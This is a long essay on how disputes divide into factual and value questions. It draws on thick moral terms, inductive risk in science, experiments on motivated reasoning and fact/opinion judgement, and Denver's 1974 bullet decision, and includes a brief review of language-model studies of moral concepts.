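Experiments can test part of this dispute. Speakers can usually take back something they only suggested. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left a few, but one can add "by that I am not saying that she did not eat all of them" without contradiction. A speaker who says that Tom is a bachelor cannot take back that he is unmarried without contradiction. Willemsen and Reuter applied this test to thick words in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021). They recruited 868 English speakers online and analysed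 the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round.

Each participant read sentences of one type, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy", and rated from 1 to 9 how much the speaker contradicted herself. Six of the thick words were negative, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six were positive, including "honest" and "courageous". Some participants saw the words applied to a person's behaviour, and others saw them applied to a person's character.

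| What the speaker took back | Average contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that usually goes with the words | 3.04 |
| The praise in a positive word (behaviour) | 5.98 |
| The praise in a positive word (character) | 6.22 |
| The criticism in a negative word (character) | 7.21 |
| The criticism in a negative word (behaviour) | 7.29 |
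| Part of the literal meaning ("a couch, but not furniture") | 7.33 |

The criticism a word conveys was about as hard to take back as literal meaning. "Cruel" had the highest rating of any thick word, 8.05 when applied to behaviour, close to the 8.07 for calling something a couch but denying that it is furniture. "Honest" had the lowest, 5.12, and opinions about it varied widely.

Willemsen and Reuter offer two explanations for the gap between positive and negative words. The first is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being so cruel that it is good. However, the gap also appeared when the words described someone's character, where such exceptions should matter less. The second is that criticism damages reputations, so people are less willing to let a speaker withdraw it. If so, the ratings for negative words partly measure disapproval of the speaker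 as well as what the words mean.

These results count heavily against the idea that "cruel" merely suggests criticism, as "some" suggests "not all". They don't refute Väyrynen, whose theory also implies that bluntly withdrawing the criticism will sound wrong. Väyrynen argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that speakers can set the evaluation aside less directly. For example, "Whether or not there's anything wrong with it, the site enables drug use" sounds acceptable to at least some people. Willemsen and Reuter tested only blunt withdrawals. They also left out words whose evaluation many people reject, such as those of sexual morality, and Väyrynen's clearest evidence comes from those words. "Enables" is probably closer to those words than to "cruel", because the two sides don't share the attitude that goes with it.

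### Disputes about how to use a word

People also argue about what a thick word should mean. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe two cooks who taste the same chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't, although they agree about how it tastes. On this analysis, each cook says something true by their own threshold for "spicy" and is also pressing the other to adopt that threshold. The threshold matters to them because if they agree to call the chili spicy, they will probably stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

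Some disputes about usage are factual rather than negotiations. If a visitor asks what counts as tall around here, the answer is a factual claim about how local people talk. The cooks have no settled local usage to report, so they are arguing over what the usage should be. We count this as a value question, even though neither cook has mentioned a value. Plunkett and Sundell think such disputes are common, such as when people argue over who should count as "rich" when a government sets taxes. A council arguing over whether supervised injection "is enabling" may also be arguing over how the word should be used, since the label will affect how residents vote.

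Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right as a warning against using the idea too freely. Frances and Oscar could agree on how to use "enables" and still disagree about what the city owes its residents. And two editors can negotiate whether "data" takes a plural verb without any moral disagreement.

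### Barring the word "enables"

Chalmers recommends a *method of elimination* for finding out what a particular dispute is about. First we bar the disputed word. Then we look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead reasonable parties to accept the original claim, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to reject it. If we find such a sentence, the dispute was about more than the word; otherwise, it was usually about the word alone.

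Suppose again that Frances and Oscar both expect that the site won't change the amount of drug use, and that a mediator bars "enables" and similar words such as "facilitates" and "encourages". Oscar says, "The city will give people a clean room to take drugs in, and someone to watch over them." Frances agrees. She says, "Nobody will take drugs who wouldn't have taken them anyway," and Oscar agrees. The mediator then asks Oscar whether it is wrong for the city to give this help. Oscar says it isn't, and that the real trouble is the dealing and the needles outside.

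The dispute about "enables" is now resolved. Oscar used the word to mean helping people who take drugs, while Frances used it to mean causing more drug use. They agree that the site would do the first and not the second. They still disagree about whether to open the site because their forecasts of deaths and disorder differ.

Now suppose everything goes the same way until the mediator's last question, but Oscar answers, "Yes. A city ought not to help people do something so harmful, even to save lives." Frances denies this. If she accepted it, she would also accept the charge Oscar makes with "enables", and if he gave it up, he would withdraw the charge. So Oscar's answer is part of the original dispute, and the remaining disagreement is about values.

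The mediator could try again and bar "ought", "should", "wrong" and every other moral word. Frances and Oscar would then have no disagreement they could still state, since they agree on the facts. That would not show that they had been arguing over the word "ought". Chalmers allows for this exception, which he calls *vocabulary exhaustion*. Some concepts are so basic that no simpler words can express a dispute about them, and he thinks the moral "ought" is plausibly one. A careless mediator or model could wrongly call the dispute semantic even before barring the moral words, just because the two sides agree on the facts.

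Oscar's first letter alone does not show which of these conversations the model is in, but the model could list both possibilities and the question that would distinguish them.

Chalmers's test also avoids much of the trouble over "cruel", because the replacement sentence only has to capture something the parties disagree about, not mean the same as the original. Even if McDowell is right that no neutral description matches "cruel", we can bar the word from Frances's and Oscar's letters and ask whether preventing deaths justifies standing by. If they came to agree on that, and on everything else they could say without the word, a defender of fusion might insist that they could still disagree about whether standing by was cruel. Chalmers would ask what difference the answer would make, apart from the word's political force.

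### What studies of language models have measured

We found no study that tests whether a language model can split a thick term into a description and an evaluation, or that runs the cancellation test on one. The nearest work is on related abilities.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models represent five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model short scenarios and recorded the numbers it computed while processing them. For each concern, they averaged these numbers across the scenarios about that concern, then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that might represent that concern. These directions helped to distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled with different concerns. Adding a direction to the model's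 computations also shifted its moral judgements in predictable ways.

So the models distinguish kinds of moral concern, and the distinction affects what they write. But a story about hurting someone differs from a story about betraying a friend both in what happens and in which value is at stake, so a direction that separates the two stories could reflect either difference or both. Finding a split between description and condemnation in "cruel" would require pairs of texts that describe the same act and differ only in whether the writer condemns it.

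In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen searched large collections of text for evaluative words. They found that "truly" and "really" often highlight the evaluative side of an adjective, which helps to distinguish words like "courageous" from plain descriptions like "narrow". A tool could use such patterns to flag a loaded word in a letter, but we still wouldn't know what the writer would say without it.

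A search for loaded or ambiguous words would also miss most of the cases where people misunderstand each other. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tests whether models notice when people who seem to agree have understood something differently. Disagreements about definitions made up only 24.2% of its test set, and 18.1% of 116 participant-confirmed cases from real meetings. More often, people differed over things like the criteria for a decision, its scope or how to carry it out.

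A model can also add a value judgement by settling on one reading of a word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an employer who asks for a "qualified" candidate. The model may pick a proxy for this and name a person, as though there were a single fact about who qualifies. The paper's argument is conceptual, but it applies to our case. A model that restates Oscar's "enables" as "increases" turns his moral objection into a forecast, which would be false if drug use stayed the same.

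### What each view predicts about a neutral restatement

The philosophical theories make different predictions about a model that restates a dispute in neutral words. Suppose we ask a model to rewrite Oscar's letter without "cruel" or any other evaluative word. We then give one group only the model's description and ask which of twenty new acts fit it. We ask a second group, who share Oscar's understanding of cruelty, which of the twenty are cruel.

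If a simple separabilist is right that a neutral description covers the same cases as "cruel", a good enough rewrite should lead both groups to pick the same acts. The first group wouldn't need to know that Oscar disapproved of anything. McDowell would expect the groups to diverge on unfamiliar cases, however long the description. They might agree if the model included a word like "needless", but that word is itself evaluative, since it implies that the suffering wasn't required for anything worth having.

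Elstein and Hurka would also expect a strictly neutral rewrite to fail. They would expect a better match if the model could keep one thin evaluation, as in "suffering that no sufficient good justifies", and readers knew what Oscar counts as a sufficient good. That restatement shows Frances which value judgement to question, though it isn't neutral.

Väyrynen's theory bears more on tone than on which acts the readers pick. He allows that the descriptive part of a thick word may vary with context, so a paraphrase that suits Oscar's letter may not suit the next one. Changing the grammar around the word wouldn't remove the criticism, so "Is the site cruel?" and "Frances denies that the site is cruel" would be little better than the original. The model would have to replace the word or say whose judgement the word expresses.

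If the two groups diverged, that would be evidence against the simple split, but it wouldn't show whether McDowell or Elstein and Hurka are right, since all three expect it. The divergence could also mean that the model had written a poor description. Comparing the model's rewrites with ones by careful human writers would help show whether the limit lies in the model or in the language.

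## How do values enter scientific findings?

A statement can depend on values even when it contains no loaded words. "Dioxin causes cancer in rats" is a factual claim with no thick words, but someone had to decide that the evidence was strong enough to make it, and that decision can depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Values can also enter through what scientists choose to measure, since a finding about "well-being" depends on what the researchers counted as well-being. So the scientific findings that Frances and Oscar each quote to the council may depend partly on somebody's values.

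### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. As Douglas explains in *Values in Science*, the argument starts from the premise that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that it is probable enough, and the required probability depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should be surer that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is called *inductive risk*.

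A little decision theory makes the argument exact. Suppose an agency must report either "this chemical is harmful" or "this chemical is not harmful", and thinks that the probability of harm is p. Let L1 be the cost of a false alarm and L2 the cost of a miss, and assume that a correct report costs nothing. Then

Expected cost of reporting "harmful" = (1 − p) × L1

Expected cost of reporting "not harmful" = p × L2

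The agency does better to report "harmful" when the first cost is lower than the second, which is when

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Suppose two agencies have read the same studies and both put p at 0.4. The first thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 0.1 and it reports that the chemical is harmful. The second thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, perhaps because a ban would close factories, so its threshold is 0.9 and it reports that the chemical is not harmful. The agencies agree about the evidence and differ only over which mistake is worse, but a newspaper would say that the scientists disagree about the facts.

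"The chemical is harmful" is still a factual claim, because what a ban would cost has no bearing on whether the chemical is harmful. But that cost affects whether an agency *says* it is harmful, so we can't infer the agency's beliefs from its report, just as we couldn't infer Frances's and Nadia's beliefs from their votes.

### Values in the data

Scientists also make uncertain judgements long before they write their conclusions. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years and compared them with a control group. The researchers then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

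Anyone who reads a doubtful slide can err in two ways. Calling too many slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is and leads to needless regulation, while calling too few cancerous leaves people exposed. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent and led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee such consequences should weigh them, as other people must. Emergency rooms, for instance, admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack because missing a real one is much worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

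Careful people can read an ambiguous slide differently for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the slides don't show that any of the readers was thinking about it. Betz (2013) points out in *In defence of the value free ideal* that a scientist could even settle doubtful cases by rolling a die, and it isn't obvious what value judgement that would involve. The moral version of the argument therefore seems stronger than the version that says values are unavoidable, because a scientist could roll the die, but it would be irresponsible when people's health depends on the result.

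These arguments are against the *value-free ideal*, which holds that social and ethical values should play no part in the step from evidence to conclusion. Under the ideal, values may still influence which questions scientists study, how they treat their subjects and what society does with the results. In *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, Stamenkovic (2023) says the ideal was originally meant to protect the truth of scientific knowledge, the autonomy of those who use it and the public's trust. Betz adds the democratic reason that elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals.

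### Can scientists just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, and should only assign probabilities to them. If both agencies had reported only the probability, 0.4, the council could have applied its own threshold. Reporting probabilities would also help because a single finding has many uses, which can require different thresholds. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, illustrates this with the belt buckle. If it breaks in class, your trousers fall down, but if it breaks while you are climbing a mountain, you may die. A scientist who declares the buckle sound can't have used the right threshold for both situations.

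Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4, and must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Douglas agrees that estimating the uncertainty only moves the value judgement to the estimate itself. Making such an estimate may also be impractical. For example, epidemiologists often learn the cause of a death from the death certificate, and how often certificates are wrong about a rare disease such as soft-tissue sarcoma is not well known.

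Rudner's reply seems too hasty about belief, since a person can be 40% confident of something without first accepting a second hypothesis about their own confidence. It is more convincing about published numbers. Suppose a strict reading of the liver slides gives a probability of 0.3 and a generous reading gives 0.5, and an agency that fears misses publishes only the second figure. A council with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9 would act the same way on either number, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would decide differently. Values can therefore still influence a published probability, though they have less room to do so than with a verdict.

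Betz would have the agency publish both figures. Scientists can report a range of readings, run several models and vary the standard of statistical significance, instead of choosing one of each. They can also hedge their claims, with phrases like "it is consistent with what we know that…" or "if we accept this error rate, we find that…". One objection is that a hedged claim might itself be wrong. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening the claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", which nobody hesitates to rely on.

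Betz's main example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors say only that a process is poorly understood. As the level rises, they may give the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, a range, and, at the highest level, a full probability distribution.

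Critics doubt that this removes the values. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, note that scientists who describe a range of possibilities must still decide which ones to include and how plausible to make each sound. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and remains subject to the argument from inductive risk.

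Very safe claims also tend to be uninformative. An agency might be certain that the drug-consumption site would prevent between 0 and 20 deaths a year. If Frances expects 50 disorder incidents, her result could be anything from −50 to +750, so she still doesn't know whether to support the site. Betz can fairly answer that the council should decide how cautious to be when the range is wide. But if the council asks for a narrower range, the agency must decide how much evidence is enough to rule out 0 or 20, and that again depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

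Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, according to Elliott and Richards, though some philosophers are trying to revive a form of it. Stamenkovic proposes that scientists should minimise the influence of values when they accept or reject a claim, without expecting to eliminate it. This aim seems sensible whether or not the value-free ideal is right, and stating probabilities and hedging claims both help achieve it.

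### Can scientists hand their values over separately?

Winsberg argues that when values can't be kept out of a finding, scientists can't in practice list them so that readers with other values could adjust the result. Suppose a truck is coming and you ask a friend who is an expert on trucks whether you have time to cross the road. The friend's "yes" depends on when the truck will arrive and on how much worse it would be for you to be hit than to wait. Many proposals for managing values in science assume that one person could state the second part separately and pass it to the other. Winsberg calls this "packaging" values for transfer.

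One difficulty is that values can guide choices only if we know how much each one matters relative to the others. If you tell your friend to err on the side of safety but not by how much, they can't tell whether to use the more cautious of two speed detectors, let alone make a dozen such choices in a row.

Scientists also make many choices, each of which can depend on many values. Winsberg's example is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, which predicted that a price of 10 rand per standard drink would prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. The modellers divided drinkers into fifths by wealth. Dividing them into tenths would have shown whether the policy harmed the very poorest while benefiting those just above them. Someone who cares a great deal about that would want tenths, while someone who cares more about the lives saved might prefer fifths, because the extra detail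 could distract people from a good policy. The choice might even depend on how much a person discounts losses to the poor thirty years from now, which is separate from the discount rate the modellers chose openly.

Winsberg's last and most ambitious reason is the *entanglement thesis*, that nobody, including the person who made a decision, can fully untangle the beliefs and values behind it. Winsberg accepts that beliefs and values are different things, but claims that people act on the two together and can't reliably tell afterwards how much each contributed. We suggested earlier that asking Nadia for her probabilities was a way to separate her beliefs from her values. If Winsberg is right, this would help less than it seems, because what she wants might affect her answer.

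The first two reasons are convincing, at least against the hope of a complete list. The third depends on how well people know their own minds, which is an empirical question, but Winsberg mostly treats the answer as self-evident. Most decisions also don't need a complete list. Winsberg grants that if your friend values your life at 1,234 times the benefit of crossing, and you value it at 1,269 times, you can probably trust your friend's advice. You need to know only whether your values differ enough to change the answer, and a rough comparison will often show that.

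### Values in the concepts

Even perfect evidence would leave some values in science, because some scientific terms depend on values. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, imagines a psychologist who defines a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. Anyone can then check whether Sam is violent by counting. But the psychologist chose to count aggression because people think it matters, and Sam's parents will still hear "violent" as a criticism.

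Dupré's best example is inflation. Suppose food prices rise by 10% and air fares fall by 10%. If the country spends equal amounts on the two, an index weighted by total spending shows no inflation, yet a pensioner who never flies pays 10% more. The choice of index depends on whether the purpose is to protect pensioners or, say, to save taxpayers money. Dupré concludes that we can't draw a sharp line between fact and value in the language we use about ourselves and our societies, though most of physics may be value-free because it has little bearing on what we care about.

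That conclusion seems stronger than the example supports. Once we have chosen an index, the figure it gives is a matter of fact, and the pensioner and the taxpayer could agree on both figures while disagreeing about which should set the pension. But readers can't tell from the word "inflation" that anyone chose an index.

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, defines a *mixed claim* as an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Some psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of good feelings over bad, others as satisfaction with one's life or as flourishing. Choosing among these definitions partly means judging what makes a life go well.

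Suppose a survey finds that people near the drug-consumption site feel more anxious than they used to but are just as satisfied with their lives. Oscar, who defines well-being by feelings, says the site has lowered it. Frances, who defines it by life satisfaction, says it has not. They accept every number in the survey, so although they seem to disagree about the site's effects, a larger survey would not settle the dispute. This makes the role of values more fundamental in mixed claims than in inductive risk. As Elliott and Richards point out, the consequences of error matter less as the evidence improves, but the choice of a definition does not depend on uncertainty.

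An obvious remedy is to put the definition into the claim. Alexandrova takes this idea from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted scientists to judge how far something meets a given standard without endorsing the standard. Scientists would then report, "If well-being is a balance of good feelings over bad, the site lowered it." Frances and Oscar could both accept that sentence.

Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose which definitions to investigate, because there are far too many to study them all. Scientists also can't leave the choice to philosophers or the public and then study only the facts, because similar choices recur throughout the research. Researchers studying children's well-being, for instance, may have to decide what counts as healthy parental involvement. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to think that attachment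 is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what institutions did to orphans.

The first objection barely weakens Nagel's proposal, since even under the value-free ideal, values may influence which questions scientists study. The second is more serious because each new choice adds another "if", and a finding with fifteen of them is not much use to a council. But for a dispute between two people, we need only the definitions they disagree about, and Frances and Oscar disagree about one.

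### Working without a clean split

Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science, subject to three rules. Scientists should state the value judgements in their measures, check whether the finding holds under rival judgements and, if it doesn't, let the people affected help choose between them. Sometimes the second step is enough, because a policy that makes people both happier and more satisfied raises well-being whether it is defined as happiness or satisfaction. For the third, Alexandrova cites Britain's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what its measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure covered a broad mixture, from life satisfaction to life expectancy.

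Disclosure works better for some choices than for others. If your friend says only that they used the Acme speed detector, and that a rival brand would have given the opposite answer, you learn almost nothing unless you know about detectors. Winsberg thinks it would help more to know how your friend weighed the risk to your life against the value of crossing. Readers of a scientific report likewise need to know that someone made a choice and how it affects the result.

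An agency can show this by giving its result under several thresholds. For the chemical, with a probability of 0.3 on the strict reading of the slides and 0.5 on the generous one, the report might include this table:

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Threshold | Strict reading (0.3) | Generous reading (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 0.1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 2 : 3 | 0.4 | Not harmful | Harmful |
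| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | Not harmful | Not harmful |

Readers can find the row nearest to their own view, and how the agency read the slides matters only to those near the middle. The agency still makes some choices for readers, such as which two readings to show, but it makes fewer of them. Both sides of the argument over the value-free ideal can accept conditional findings like these. Betz recommends them as a way to keep values out, and notes with some surprise that Douglas recommends them too.

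In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) similarly suggests that policy advisers should state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up several policy packages that serve different goals.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, go further and doubt that people can fix their goals before considering the means. On the usual division of labour, politicians choose a goal, such as limiting global warming to 2°C, and experts find the means. (Proposals for a "science court" divide the work similarly, with experts ruling on the facts before politicians apply their values.) But the means have side effects that can be a reason to change the goal. If keeping warming below 2°C required so much land for energy crops that food became scarce, people who had supported the target might reasonably want a different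 one.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want researchers to work with the people affected to map several *policy paths*, each with its goal, means, side effects and conflicts with other goals. Politicians and the public would then compare whole paths, and might revise their goals as they learned what each path would involve. For the drug-consumption site, the paths might include a large central site, a mobile van, and more treatment places with no site. Oscar might find that he accepts more disorder for each death prevented once he sees the drawbacks of the other options.

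This is a problem for the swap test, which holds each person's values fixed while we change their beliefs. If Oscar's values shift as he learns, the test shows what he would conclude with his current values, which he may not keep. Mapping has problems too. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that it is arduous and uncertain, and someone still has to decide which paths and side effects to include.

### Answering "is it safe?"

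A person who answers "is it safe?" with a plain yes has estimated the chance of harm, decided which harms count and judged that the remaining risk is worth taking, but the person who asked hears only the yes. Leaving those judgments unstated often does no damage. Hardly anybody's values would change the answer to whether it is safe to handle plutonium with bare hands, because the evidence is so strong and the harm so great. Someone standing at the kerb as a truck approaches needs a one-word answer.

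The plain answer causes trouble when the people who might rely on it have different thresholds and the probability falls between them. A doctor can ask what a patient is most afraid of, but an agency publishes one finding for everyone. A language model may likewise give thousands of people the same answer without knowing whether each is going to class or going climbing. Saying "no" to everyone as a precaution would also be a value judgement, as would refusing to answer, because people lose something when they avoid a thing that was safe.

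A better answer includes the point at which the advice would change. By the formula above, it makes sense to treat the chemical as harmful if a miss would be more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold is 2.3 on the strict reading of the slides and 1 on the generous one. So a scientist or a model could reply, "The chance of harm is between 30% and 50%. If missing a real danger would be at least three times as bad for you as avoiding the chemical needlessly, avoid it." A parent could act on that without knowing how to interpret slides of rat livers.

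## How well do people divide their own disputes?

Advice that comes with a threshold helps only people who know how much a missed danger would matter to them, and the swap test requires even more self-knowledge. We can check a language model's account of a dispute by asking the people in it, but only if they can answer the test's questions accurately. Otherwise, we need another standard.

### Do people know what their conclusions depend on?

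Arguments about the death penalty often turn to whether it deters murder, which is a factual question. For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, of whom 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most knew little about the relevant facts. They also said that their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong.

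When asked for their reasons, respondents tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude doesn't come from reasoned beliefs and may instead be an emotional reflection of how people see themselves politically.

A more charitable explanation is that many respondents had several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and were right that losing one would not change their position. For example, they may have believed both that murderers deserve to die and that executions deter murder. To test this explanation, we would have to take away several reasons at once.

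People who say "My view wouldn't change" are also predicting their own reactions, and they could be wrong. National polls suggest that this prediction was roughly right for the death penalty. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought that the death penalty deters murder fell from 62% in 1985 to 34% in 2006, while support for the death penalty fell only from 72% to 65%. These were different samples two decades apart, but many people must have supported the death penalty without believing that it deters murder.

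The Californians were less clear about which policy they supported. Many endorsed a mandatory death penalty for the most serious crimes, yet there was no crime for which a majority wanted to execute everyone convicted. Ellsworth and Ross think people chose "mandatory" to show how strongly they felt. A model that took the word literally would misdescribe their position even before analyzing their reasons.

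### When beliefs follow values

Frances's forecasts all favour the site, and Oscar's all count against it. A site could easily save many lives and also cause a lot of disorder, but few people on either side of such a dispute seem to expect both.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found the same pattern in invented dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and in real ones, such as capital punishment. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do. In another experiment, people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essay changed readers' beliefs about the costs and benefits of capital punishment, even though it contained no information about them.

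Values also affect whom people believe. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked 1,500 American adults whether a fictional scientist with excellent credentials was a trustworthy expert. They varied only what he had written about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. People who favoured equality and collective responsibility tended to accept him as an expert if he called climate change dangerous, and people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom tended to accept him if he called the danger unproven. In a 2012 study of 1,540 adults, Kahan and others found that the gap between the two groups' views of climate risk was wider among people who scored higher on science and arithmetic, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the division.

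This can be rational. If you are already 90% sure that the climate is warming dangerously, a scientist who denies it gives you some reason to doubt his judgement. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, accepts that biased readings of evidence are sometimes defensible, if people make the conditions explicit.

That defence does not apply to Liu and Ditto's essays, which gave readers no evidence about consequences. It also fits poorly with *Motivated Political Reasoning*, by Barron, Becker and Huck, which reports a preregistered experiment on 1,500 Americans. They found that moral values had a causal effect on factual beliefs through people's existing political leanings. Offering people money to distort their beliefs had no such effect.

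MacCoun also describes the best-known experiment on how partisans read evidence. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, and gave each two invented studies. One compared murder rates between states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the students, the first study supported deterrence and the second did not, and for the other half the results were reversed. Students on each side rated the study that agreed with them more highly, and found flaws in a method that they would have praised if the result had been different.

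The students also reported becoming more extreme, though this result has held up less well. Guess and Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found that people generally moved a little towards the evidence they read, whichever side they started on.

So facts can change people's minds, but a change in someone's values may also change their forecasts. If a friend persuaded Oscar that it is acceptable for a city to assist with drug use, he might soon also expect fewer needles in the street. The swap test would still correctly identify his forecasts as a crux, but it would not show that a conversation about ethics was the way to change them.

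### Telling a factual statement from an opinion

Classifying a single sentence as factual or opinion should be easier than finding a crux. In Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), 5,035 American adults classified ten statements, five factual and five opinion. A statement counted as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was inaccurate. Most people got at least three of the five right in each set, but roughly a quarter got most or all of them wrong.

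In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) used the same ten statements and two new ones in a 2019 survey. On average, respondents classified 60% of the twelve statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance. Only 26% recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a factual statement. It is false, and Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people call a false claim an opinion because they think others are entitled to believe it. In *That's just, like, your opinion*, Goldberg and Marquart (2024) found that people in ten European countries had similar difficulty with statements about the European Union.

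Partisanship explains some of the errors. In Pew's survey, 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans classed "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans (37% against 17%) to class as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy". Mettler and Mondak found that people with more education and political knowledge made fewer random errors but about as many partisan ones.

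Some of this partisanship is insincere. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, suspected that people use the question "fact or opinion?" to say what they think of the statement. In four experiments with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel, they let some people say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before classifying it. This narrowed the gap between the parties. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. Accuracy didn't improve, however, because party loyalty had led people to the right answer about as often as it had led them to hide a right answer they knew.

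The official answers are open to question too. Pew classed "Applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." as borderline, and Mettler and Mondak explain that current data can't settle a prediction. By the definitions used here, it is a factual claim, like any forecast. The minimum-wage statement is closer to a mixed claim, since economists can study what a higher minimum wage does, but whether the result is a healthy economy depends partly on what we want from an economy. Mettler and Mondak now think one of the statements labeled factual, that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, is borderline. A respondent whose answer to such an item is marked wrong may have noticed something about it that the label leaves out.

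### How Denver chose a bullet

People may do better when somebody organises the division for them. *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (Hammond and Adelman, 1976) describes the classic case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said the old bullets often failed to stop an armed person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the new bullets were "dum-dum" bullets, which international law bans in war, and would cause much worse injuries.

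Other American cities were having the same dispute. According to *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, opponents also cited the danger to bystanders, and defenders of the change replied that the traditional police bullet didn't comply with the laws of war either.

In Denver, both sides brought ballistics experts to public hearings and asked them which bullet was best. Hammond and Adelman saw that this question left the experts to decide how much injury to a suspect was acceptable to keep an officer safe, a decision that belonged to the city. They divided the work into three steps.

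The researchers first asked city officials and representatives of the interested groups to rate hypothetical bullets. Each bullet came with scores for stopping effectiveness, severity of injury and threat to bystanders, but no name or technical details. From the ratings, the researchers could calculate how much weight each person gave to each factor. People disagreed about the weights.

Separately, ballistics and medical experts scored about 80 real bullets on the same three scales, without saying which bullet the city should use. The researchers then combined the experts' scores, giving the three considerations equal weight, which the city had chosen because the groups differed. The calculation selected a hollow-point bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people severely or endanger bystanders. The city council accepted it.

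The method succeeded partly because such a bullet existed. Suppose the old bullet and two new ones, A and B, have the following scores out of 100, where higher is always better, so that a high score for injury means milder injuries. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Equal weights | Stopping counts most (60:20:20) | Injury counts most (20:60:20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
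| Old bullet | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 47 |
| Bullet A | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 57 | 55 |
| Bullet B | 85 | 15 | 55 | 52 | 65 | 37 |

Bullet A beats the old one whatever the weights, so the police and their critics could agree to replace the old bullet without agreeing on values. They would still disagree about whether to choose A or B. Equal weights would favour A, but neither side holds those weights. Denver's critics had assumed that more stopping power must mean worse injuries, and separating the scores from the weights exposed this factual error. If they had been right, the city would have faced a much harder choice, and we can't tell from this case whether the method would have helped.

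The researchers also settled some value questions when they designed the exercise. Their three scales left no room for the objection that police should not use a type of bullet banned in war, however mild its effects. The weights also depend on how the scales are drawn. If the bullets barely differ in their threat to bystanders, stretching that small difference over a full 100 points gives it as much influence as a large difference in injury. There was also no comparison case, so we can't tell whether a good mediator would have done as well with a simpler method.

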